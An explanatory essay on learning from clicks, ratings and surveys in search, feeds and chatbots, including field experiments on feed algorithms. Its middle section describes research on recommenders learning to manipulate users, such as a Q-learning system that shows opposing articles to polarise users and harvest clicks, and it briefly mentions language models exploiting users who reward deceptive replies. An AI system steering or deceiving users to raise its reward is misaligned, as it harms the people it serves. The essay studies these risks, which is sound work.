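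In a live test on a search engine for scientific articles, researchers spent seven days swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the top 21. Users were about eight times as likely to examine the top position as the least-seen ones. A ranker trained on 21 days of clicks, with weights based on these examination rates, significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

Trust bias is harder to remove, because it affects people who have already looked. It makes mistaken clicks more common at the top, whereas occasional mistaken clicks would do no lasting harm if they were equally common at every position. Suppose one in ten people who look at A's place would click even an irrelevant item there. Such an item would get clicks on 9% of showings. After the operator subtracts those and rescales the rest, A's relevance is about 11% instead of 20%. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring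 does not Work* (2020) proposes such affine corrections, which subtract as well as divide. They require the operator to estimate how much users trust each position, as well as how often they look at it.

### Replies without a rank

An operator could run a swap test on the hotel agent's list of five hotels, provided the agent's sentence about each hotel stayed the same. But an operator can't run one when an agent recommends a single hotel or explains how to get a refund, because the reply has only one possible position.

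An operator can still use propensities by estimating how likely the agent was to give a particular reply. Suppose the operator wants to know how a new version would perform but has thumbs-ups only for the old version's replies. It can weight the feedback on each reply by the new version's probability of giving that reply, divided by the old version's. If the old version recommends a certain hotel 20% of the time and the new one would recommend it 40% of the time, feedback on that recommendation counts double.

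This works for a choice among a few hotels, but a written reply is a long series of choices. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product too. If the new version is 1.1 times as likely to choose each token in a 100-token reply, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and one thumbs-up on that reply counts as much as 13,800 thumbs-ups with a weight of 1.

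Such replies are also almost absent from the log. The weights must average one over everything the old version might write, so replies with a weight that large can make up at most one in 13,800. A log of 10,000 replies may well contain none, which leaves the operator with no information about them, or it may contain one that dominates the estimate. In practice the ratios partly cancel, because some tokens become more likely and others less, but a conversation can run to thousands of tokens, so the weights can still be very large. Limiting the weight to 10 would stop a single thumbs-up from dominating, but it would also undercount the replies whose probability rises most under the new version.

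The operator could instead correct only for larger choices, such as which hotel the agent recommended or whether it asked a question first. This keeps the weights manageable, but it treats an honest description of a noisy hotel and a charming description of the same hotel as the same action. If the agent writes its own descriptions, the correction misses much of what might be influencing the user.

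Comparisons carry over to conversations more easily. *Query Chains*, by Radlinski and Joachims, starts from the observation that people who don't find what they want often rephrase the query. The researchers drew comparisons from the whole sequence of queries, and the rankings learned from them beat those learned from each query separately. Similarly, if a user rejects one hotel, writes "no, nearer the station" and books the next suggestion, the operator can infer that the second hotel was better for that user without deciding how good either one was.

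Feedback is also biased by who chooses to give it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel suggest that weighting could also work for star ratings, where the propensity is the chance that a user chooses to rate. Meta could apply this to its chatbot's hearts, which users gave to goodbyes about twice as often as to the average message. If none of that difference reflects quality, a heart on a goodbye should count half as much.

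The method requires that the chance of giving feedback depend only on things the operator can observe, such as whether a message is a goodbye. But when a user dislikes a reply and closes the app without reacting, the operator can't observe the dislike. If unhappy users are less likely to react because they are unhappy, the chance of feedback depends on the opinion the operator is trying to measure.

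### Asking a random sample

An operator can avoid some of this guesswork by choosing whom to ask. *USM* (2024) recommends in-feed surveys to catch bad experiences, which ordinary feedback tends to miss because negative reactions are scarce and ranking algorithms give more weight to positive ones.

Facebook's short-video feed, Reels, is a large recent example. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey shown in randomly selected viewing sessions. Users rate how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse bias.

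The weights rest on the same idea as the click correction. Suppose Facebook asks 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones whether a video was a match. Of the frequent users, 100 answer and 70 say yes. Of the occasional users, 20 answer and 8 say yes. The raw share is 78 out of 120, or 65%. But 10% of frequent users answered and only 2% of occasional users did, so each frequent user's answer should count for ten people and each occasional user's for fifty. That gives 1,100 matches among 2,000 people, or 55%. The correction fails if the occasional users who answered were happier than those who didn't, since the weights assume that the 20 who answered are representative of the other 980.

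Because few people answer surveys, Meta trained a small model to predict the answers for everyone else. The model uses the main ranking system's predictions, such as the chance of a like, and other information about the user and the video. Videos predicted to match the user well get a modest boost in the ranking, and those predicted to match poorly move down.

Meta's post says its older rules for guessing users' interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when the rules predicted a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. For the new model, it gives an accuracy above 70%, which is the share of all predictions, positive and negative, that were right. Because these are different measures, the post does not support a report by the trade site Social Media Today that these surveys had raised Reels' alignment with users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%.

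| | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that users confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of actual matches that the system found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

All three measures improved, but they measure how well Meta can predict survey answers, not how much of the feed matches people's interests. Together, the figures imply that users called about 39% of the surveyed videos a match. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's older rules. That would be useless for choosing videos, so accuracy is a poor main measure here. The rise in precision and recall is better evidence that the surveys improved the predictions.

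The live results are more informative about the feed itself. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta had trained the model on answers to this same survey, so the better ratings warrant the same caution as Cursor's figures on lasting edits.

### Which question to ask

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls questionnaire answers high-quality because they directly reflect "the user's true satisfaction". If they did, similar questions should give much the same information. Researchers at Meta tested three questions in 18 countries, with around 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions were whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform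 for more posts like it.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues took unusual care over who answered the survey in *Retentive Relevance* (2026). It could appear after any video, including skipped ones, so it did not miss the videos people disliked most. The weights for non-response accounted for age, region, time on the platform and level of activity.

People's answers about returning correlated with their answers about interests (0.58) and time well spent (0.63), but the answers differed in how well they predicted behaviour. Without survey answers, a model correctly predicted whether a user would come back the next day 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interests, the subject of the Reels survey, raised it to only 78.2%, which was not a significant gain, and adding the answer about time well spent made no difference.

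As expected, asking people whether they will return helps to predict whether they do. The result shows that weighting for non-response cannot determine which question an operator should ask. A user who thinks they watch too many videos might truthfully answer "very likely" when asked about returning and "not at all" when asked about their time. An operator that trains on the first answer will show that user more videos of the same kind.

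Using the answers in ranking also requires caution because the predictions are often wrong. Bakhshi and colleagues boosted a video only if the model predicted at least a 76% chance that the user would express an intention to return, and demoted it only if that chance was below 38%. They chose these thresholds so that about 80% of the positive predictions and 60% of the negative ones would be right.

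In a two-week live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (with a margin of error of 0.026%), or about three extra sessions per 10,000. Presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%, which is closer to a benefit for users because it means they explicitly rejected fewer videos. The researchers acknowledge that the test was too short to establish any long-term value.

### Feed controls in users' own words

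Feed controls let users raise what matters to them, unlike surveys, where the operator chooses the question. Facebook had added "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons by 2022. Meta (2022) said the buttons gave it more direct information than likes did, but far fewer examples to learn from. It is also unclear why a user presses a button. Someone who presses "Show Less" on a video about a hotel might be tired of travel videos or object only to that presenter.

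Meta also announced a page on Facebook called "Your algorithm", where people can add and manage the topics they want to see. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. A language model interprets the answer, and recommendations change within the same session.

Written requests remove some of the inference that clicks require. A user who writes "more hotel reviews, but no luxury resorts" separates an interest in hotels from a dislike of luxury resorts, which a log of views would mix together. Position in the feed also matters less, because users can ask for something the feed has never shown them. However, the users who write such requests are not a random sample, so their requests are a poor guide to what everyone else wants. The language model can also misread a request, for example by taking "no luxury resorts" as a lack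 of interest in hotels.

Meta also still takes behaviour into account, combining what users write with everything else it knows about what they enjoy. It hasn't said which takes priority when the two conflict, for example when someone asks for less celebrity gossip but then watches every gossip video that appears. Meta has published no measured results for the new controls, so it isn't yet clear how often people use them or how long a request keeps its effect when the user's clicks contradict it.

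### What the corrected number measures

Even a perfect correction would only recover how users would have reacted under fairer conditions. In the basic click model, a user who examines a result clicks it if and only if it is relevant, so the model can't distinguish a relevant result from an attractive one. Item B's corrected score of 40% means that 40% of the people who look at B click on it. If B is a hotel above a nightclub and its listing has lovely photographs, the swap test accurately measures the appeal of the photographs, but not how good the hotel is to stay in.

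The eye-tracking study included a partial check on this. Judges rated the web pages as well as the short descriptions on the results page. In the second round, comparisons drawn from clicks agreed with the judges 83% of the time on the descriptions and 78% on the pages, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the students were looking for facts and homepages, and a judge can open a page and see whether the answer is there, whereas a guest has to stay at a hotel to judge it.

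Surveys more closely measure what people value because respondents give their opinion, but people may approve of something at the time and not benefit from it later.

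## The case that feedback rewards influence over users

Recommendations can change users' opinions, but corrections for position or non-response treat those opinions as fixed and feedback as a distorted view of them. Someone who sees a lot of angry political videos may develop a taste for them and start clicking on more. No correction would remove those clicks, because they accurately record what the person now wants. The system therefore has an influence incentive, meaning it can gain by changing users' tastes, beliefs or ratings instead of serving them.

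### Why steering pays

The argument needs one addition to the earlier notation. Let uₜ be the user's state at step t, meaning their tastes, beliefs, mood and habits, and let aₜ be what the system shows them. Then:

fₜ depends on uₜ and aₜ

uₜ₊₁ depends on uₜ and aₜ

The feedback on a video depends on who is watching, and watching it changes the viewer a little. A policy trained to raise total feedback (F) can therefore pick items that suit users as they are, or items that move users into a state in which they give later items more feedback. F counts both kinds of gain equally.

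Steering users increases total feedback only if users in some states give more feedback than users in others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect such differences. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Training strengthens whatever choices lead to high total feedback, including those that work by changing the user, even if the system doesn't understand people or intend anything.

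Suppose a video app can show a user either varied or sensational items in each of ten sessions, and assume for simplicity that each click reflects a real wish to watch. The user clicks varied items 50% of the time. They click sensational items 30% of the time in the first three sessions and 80% afterwards, because their tastes have shifted.

| | Sessions 1–3 | Sessions 4–10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
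| Varied items | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Sensational items | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 | 6.5 |

A system that maximises the next click shows varied items, because they yield 0.5 clicks against 0.3 for sensational ones. If the system instead maximises clicks over all ten sessions, it shows sensational items, which yield 6.5 clicks against 5.0. The two choices yield the same total over five sessions, and sensational items yield more over any longer period.

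People often propose a longer horizon as a remedy for clickbait. It works when bad recommendations drive people away, because a system rewarded for next month's visits loses reward if a misleading headline makes the user leave, while one rewarded only for the next click does not. When people adapt to bad recommendations instead, a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to influence them, because the system is also rewarded for the clicks that their new tastes produce.

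A short horizon protects users only partly. After a user had seen three sessions of sensational items, the one-step system would also choose them, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. It has no incentive to create the taste for sensational items, but if a big news story or a random trial creates it, the system will keep showing those items.

### Horizons that nobody chose

An operator may also train a system for the next click and accidentally get one that optimizes over a longer horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this can happen. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system causes in the people or data it later has to deal with. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learning method would not find it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

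The researchers tested for hidden incentives with a small game in which an agent either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, much as a sensational video loses clicks today and gains them later. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, and always defecting averages −0.5. But the researchers trained the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so an agent that learned as intended would defect.

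Agents trained with an ordinary method defected. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner still optimized only for the current round, but those that happened to have cooperated earlier had higher scores when compared, so the method copied them. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without selection, because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too and is collecting the benefit.

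Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increased a simulated reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training with 20 learners made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it changed readers more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The experiment shows that a different training method can increase the drift while the measure of success stays the same. It can't show that real readers drift, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation.

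Operators do something similar when they run A/B tests and keep the winner. Suppose two versions of the video app both learned from single clicks, but one happens to favour sensational items and the other a varied mix. The varied version wins a four-session test by 2.0 clicks to 1.7, but the sensational version wins a ten-session test by 6.5 to 5.0. Operators have good reasons to want longer tests, since short ones can't measure lasting value, but a longer test also gives each version more time to gain clicks from changes in its own users.

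Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from what it did earlier. In an A/B test, that would mean moving each user to another version every day. Context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly its original level in the simple tests, but it did not work well in the news recommender. In a live product, constantly moving users between versions would also prevent the operator from telling which version brought them back.

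### Polarising users to predict them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the argument to political content. They use causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it affects. One harmless path runs from a recommendation to a recorded click to the reward. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden opinions, then to later clicks and the reward. A system that can raise its reward along the second path has an incentive to change those opinions, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say that user tampering is then "learnable".

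A system that could learn to tamper with users may not have learned to, so the paper adds a test for actual tampering. It compares the system with the same system trained in an imagined world where recommendations have no effect on users' preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in any situation, the real system is exploiting its influence. This definition is useful because it covers only what the system does differently as a result of its influence, so a system that changes people only as a side effect would pass.

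Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Every article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule is a simplified version of findings from studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

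A system could gain clicks by showing this user right-wing articles first. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks if nothing changed. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the limit, they would bring 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing articles after them would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The system trained with Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their views, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it didn't use the strategy on centrists because it could not polarise them. It also used the strategy on new users whose starting opinions had not appeared in training.

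The system earned only slightly more reward than a crude baseline that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept learning to tamper when training was repeated, even though a safer policy would have done about as well. However, about three of the baseline's ten random articles come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident, so a baseline that never showed such articles would better measure the gain from tampering.

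Researchers have proposed several ways to stop an agent from altering its own reward function, but most don't apply to a recommender that changes the user's tastes and leaves the reward function intact. One remedy might still work, which is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's earlier tastes predicts. The reward for sensational videos would then stay at 0.3, so the system would gain nothing by creating a taste for them. But a user who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting the old mix, because the reward would ignore the new interest.

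### Earlier or later tastes

The example works the same way with opera in place of the sensational videos. The user clicks 30% of opera clips at first and 80% after learning to enjoy opera, so the totals are again 5.0 and 6.5. Most people would call this education and the sensational case a kind of manipulation. Because the clicks are identical, any judgment between the two cases has to rest on something other than clicks.

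One advantage of judging by the user's earlier tastes is that the system hasn't yet affected them. Ten sessions of opera, or of sensational videos, are then worth 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks, and varied items score higher. But every acquired taste then counts as a loss. Judging by later tastes respects the person who has to live with them and who knows what opera is like, but it makes any successful change count as good. As Carroll and colleagues point out, ordinary engagement measures already work this way, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would score well if the user stayed engaged.

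As a third standard, Carroll and colleagues suggest how the user's tastes would have developed without the recommender. Ideally, the user would know about all the available content and have full control over how their tastes changed. Nobody can observe such a user, so they use the tastes a user would develop from random recommendations, and call these changes natural preference shifts. This is a rough substitute, because if most uploaded videos are sensational, a random feed will be mostly sensational too, and the user's "natural" taste may shift toward sensational videos.

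They don't claim to know which changes are good. They list some changes they trust and treat any large departure from them as suspect. Their training objective adds up the value of what the user chose by three standards:

score = value by current tastes + value by initial tastes + value by natural tastes

Suppose the user in the ten-session example would have kept their initial tastes under random recommendations. Varied items then score 5.0 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 15.0, and sensational items score 6.5 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 12.5. The penalty removes the gain from steering, but it also lowers opera's score to 12.5, below that of varied items. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

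Krueger and colleagues would instead remove the system's incentive to change preferences without giving it a new incentive to preserve them, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. This seems the better way to deal with the influence incentive, because the operator doesn't have to decide whether opera is an improvement. But it doesn't address accidental changes, and an operator who worries about those still has to judge which ones are bad.

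Carroll and colleagues tested their score on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. They made users in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users into those regions. A long-horizon system drove users strongly away from their starting tastes and concentrated them in one region. A short-horizon system did the same, but more weakly.

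| Value of chosen items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| By initial tastes | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| By natural tastes | 2.0 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Sum | 9.7 | 6.3 | 16.1 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but judged by their original tastes, its users gained nothing from what they chose. With the penalty, users did gain by that measure, but engagement fell to about 8% below the short-horizon system's and about 30% below the unpenalised long-horizon system's. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, which is fair for the first comparison, but few operators would think a 30% loss slight.

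An operator also can't see users' tastes, so it would have to estimate them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past sessions to infer each user's current tastes from their choices, with the researchers assuming they knew how tastes lead to choices. The model could then simulate how users would change under an unreleased recommender. It ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, which is the main thing an operator needs to know, but it overestimated an unpenalised system trained on simulated sessions, scoring it 7.2 when the true score was 3.4. An operator that accepted any system scoring above 7 would have approved it.

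The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that influence would pay, and that real settings may not have this property.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Sceptics can reply that all of these results come from invented users whom the researchers made easy to influence. If feeds strongly shape people, changing a real feed should change its users. Several large experiments have tested this for political attitudes.

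During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

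Of two companion experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts and the other showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. The reshares experiment drew on 23,000 users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public-affairs school where Guess works. In all three experiments, the effect on polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations, according to *Meta 2020 elections experiments* (2023). If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. On average, people answered the surveys after about six weeks of the changed feed, according to the same analysis, so the results describe a shorter exposure than "three months" suggests.

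Experiments on video recommendations also found little effect on opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), details the method for three experiments with 7,851 people. Participants watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more, either mostly from the same side of the issue or equally from both sides. The slanted recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's. They changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions.

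Participants in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* watched for only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say their design doesn't address long-term exposure or especially susceptible people. In the ten-session example, an experiment that ended after the first session would show that sensational items get fewer clicks and haven't changed anyone.

A study of X, formerly Twitter, complicates the sceptics' case. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

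Turning the algorithm off changed political attitudes by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. Turning it on moved attitudes towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change with either switch.

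Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had, so they still saw much of the same material. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had used the algorithm before the experiment began and any lasting effect may already have happened.

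The evidence about the effect of turning the algorithm on comes only from the roughly 1,200 participants who began on the chronological feed, so it is thinner than the total sample suggests. These participants had chosen an unusual setting and may react differently from other people. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not change the result, but they may still differ in something the researchers did not record, such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed.

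Changing a feed can also change hostility between parties. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in participants' feeds. The ten-day experiment, run with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, changed how participants felt about the other party. The researchers chose posts for their likely effect on polarisation, whereas turning off a feed's algorithm changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out.

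### Changing people and learning to change them

Feeds do sometimes change people, though modestly, and starting to use an algorithm may have a larger effect than stopping. None of the field experiments tests the stronger claim behind the influence incentive, that systems learn to change people because the change brings more feedback.

The X study comes closest to showing tampering. Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and changed whom people followed, which affects their later feedback. But the extra engagement may have come from livelier posts, since those in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. The algorithm could have promoted conservative activists because their posts got immediate reactions, or because of choices by the company. In either case, the change in users' attitudes would be a side effect, which is not tampering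 under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

The null results are also weaker evidence against the influence incentive than they look, because they concern political attitudes. If a system is rewarded for play time, a user's opinion of the minimum wage affects its reward only if it affects what the user watches. A habit of opening the app at breakfast or a reduced patience for long videos might increase the reward much more. If the incentive exists, we should expect whichever change in users raises feedback most easily, and there is no particular reason for that to be polarisation.

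How much the incentive matters in practice also depends on how systems are trained. Kuaishou's play-time reward, for example, gives a recommendation no direct credit for what the user watches next week. Systems like this may change people a good deal through repetition, but long A/B tests are the main way they could be optimized to do so. Carroll and colleagues report growing use of reinforcement learning for long-term engagement, including work at YouTube and Meta. In that work, the incentive to influence users is part of the training objective.

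Direct evidence would have to show a system accepting less positive feedback now to get more from the same user later, and succeeding because the user had changed. Researchers have seen this in simulations. Language models have also learned to exploit users who give positive feedback to harmful or deceptive replies, but those users were simulated too. An operator could look for the effect in a real product by training two policies on the same logs, only one of which gets credit for later sessions, and examining where their recommendations differ. If the policy with that credit keeps choosing items that users reject at first and accept after a few weeks, the operator would still have to find out whether those users had simply learned to enjoy something unfamiliar, such as opera.

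## Whether clicks and ratings track what users value

All three positions depend on how closely feedback (F) tracks value to the user (V). If the two rarely diverge, an operator can train on behaviour and fix the exceptions, but if they often do, counting clicks more accurately won't show the operator what users value. The evidence differs between search engines, feeds and chatbots, largely because users find out at different times, or never, whether they got what they wanted.

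### Searching more because the results are worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more relevant compared with the results around them. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Queries per user and revenue per user were the nearest short-term measures of those goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement.

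Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × (sessions ÷ user) × (queries ÷ session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the operator decides how many users get each version, so the total number of queries can change only through sessions per user and queries per session. An increase in sessions per user is usually good, since satisfied people come back with new tasks, but an increase in queries per session is usually bad, since it suggests that people are struggling with their current task.

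Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. A bug raises queries per session to 2.4, and annoyed users cut back to 9.5 sessions. The total rises 14% to 22.8 queries, although people are using the search engine less often. It would drop below 20 only if sessions fell by more than a sixth, and a short experiment could easily end before that happened.

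An operator's north-star metric is the measure it treats as its real goal, which takes more time and resources to collect. Bing made sessions per user a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments. Kohavi and colleagues want queries per session to go down, but only if users still complete their tasks, because the number also falls when people give up. They would accept a rise in revenue only if it didn't reduce sessions per user.

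Sessions per user is still a measure of behaviour, and it can rise when a search fails. Somebody who fails to find a hotel on Monday and tries again on Tuesday adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

### Searches that succeed without a click

Someone who wants a pharmacy's opening hours may read them on the results page and leave. The log then shows a query and no click, just as it would if the person had found nothing and given up. AI-written answers at the top of the page can have the same effect for questions that used to take several clicks, such as how two phone contracts compare. If a search engine's reward counted every missing click as a failure, the engine could raise its reward by keeping answers off the page so that people had to click to find them.

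Some clicks never reach the log. Most sites record a click by having the browser contact a server as the user leaves the page, and some of these messages get lost. In one experiment that Kohavi and colleagues describe, extra code made the page slightly slower after each click, and recorded clicks went up because more messages had time to arrive. An increase in recorded clicks therefore does not always mean that people are clicking more.

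To interpret a missing click, an operator has to look at what the user does next, but most of the possible signals can be read in two ways.

| What the user does | If the answer worked | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves without clicking | Read the answer on the page | Gave up or tried another search engine |
| Keeps the answer on screen for a minute | Read it with interest | Couldn't find the relevant part |
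| Rephrases the query | Wanted to know more | Got an answer to a different question |
| Returns the next day | Had a new task | Was still working on the old one |

Combining the signals helps. A user who reads an answer for 20 seconds, doesn't rephrase the query and returns two days later with an unrelated question was probably satisfied. But these signals indicate only that the user stopped looking. If an AI answer confidently gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy, the user closes the page and the log records a quick success. When the user finds the pharmacy locked an hour later, the log doesn't record it. The operator can find such errors by having people check a sample of answers against reliable sources, or by asking users later how things turned out.

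### What Twitter's ranking promoted

A feed has no task to complete, so an operator can't ask whether the user finished it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users which posts they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking selected for each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

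Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions its author was expressing, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The newest tweets came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, so the comparison measures what the ranking added to those choices. The numbers below are the differences between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

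| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (each by 0.24), and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side (by 0.17). They made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed Twitter's A/B tests would favour versions that put people in a good mood.

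Overall, users preferred Twitter's ranked tweets to a newest-first list. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations, even though the ranking drew on predictions of ten kinds of engagement and the newest-first list was not sorted for quality at all. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than newest first. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking, so an operator that judged the ranking by time spent would have seen only an improvement.

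Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply, and users didn't see more from their own side. So a feed based on what people say they want may serve each of them better but still be one-sided, unless the operator adds a goal that users didn't ask for.

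This was an exploratory analysis of a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). People may also say they don't want angry tweets because they feel they shouldn't want them. If so, the survey understates how much people enjoy these tweets, and a defender of engagement could argue that clicks reflect what people want more accurately than their survey answers do.

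### Chips and salad

That defence assumes that people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions this with the example of a party guest who has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been a safer guess, even though the host would have seen the same empty bowl.

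Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while "system 2" thinks ahead. They count only system 2's wishes as what the user really wants. They also assume that the operator only wants to make users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour and not from greed.

In the simplest version, the user watches a series of videos. After each one, system 2 wants more with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and later videos are worth nothing to it. Until then, each video is worth v on average. Every video, wanted or not, takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. With probability p, a video appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next without deciding whether to continue. The user can leave only after a video that does not appeal to system 1.

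System 2 therefore gets 1/(1 − q) worthwhile videos on average. Once it has had enough, the user watches another p/(1 − p) videos before getting a chance to leave. As long as visiting is worthwhile at all, this gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Raising either q or p makes sessions longer. But if v is greater than W, raising q makes them more valuable, while raising p makes them less so. With v = 2 and W = 1, the numbers look like this:

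| | q | p | Videos per session | Value of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos more worth watching | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
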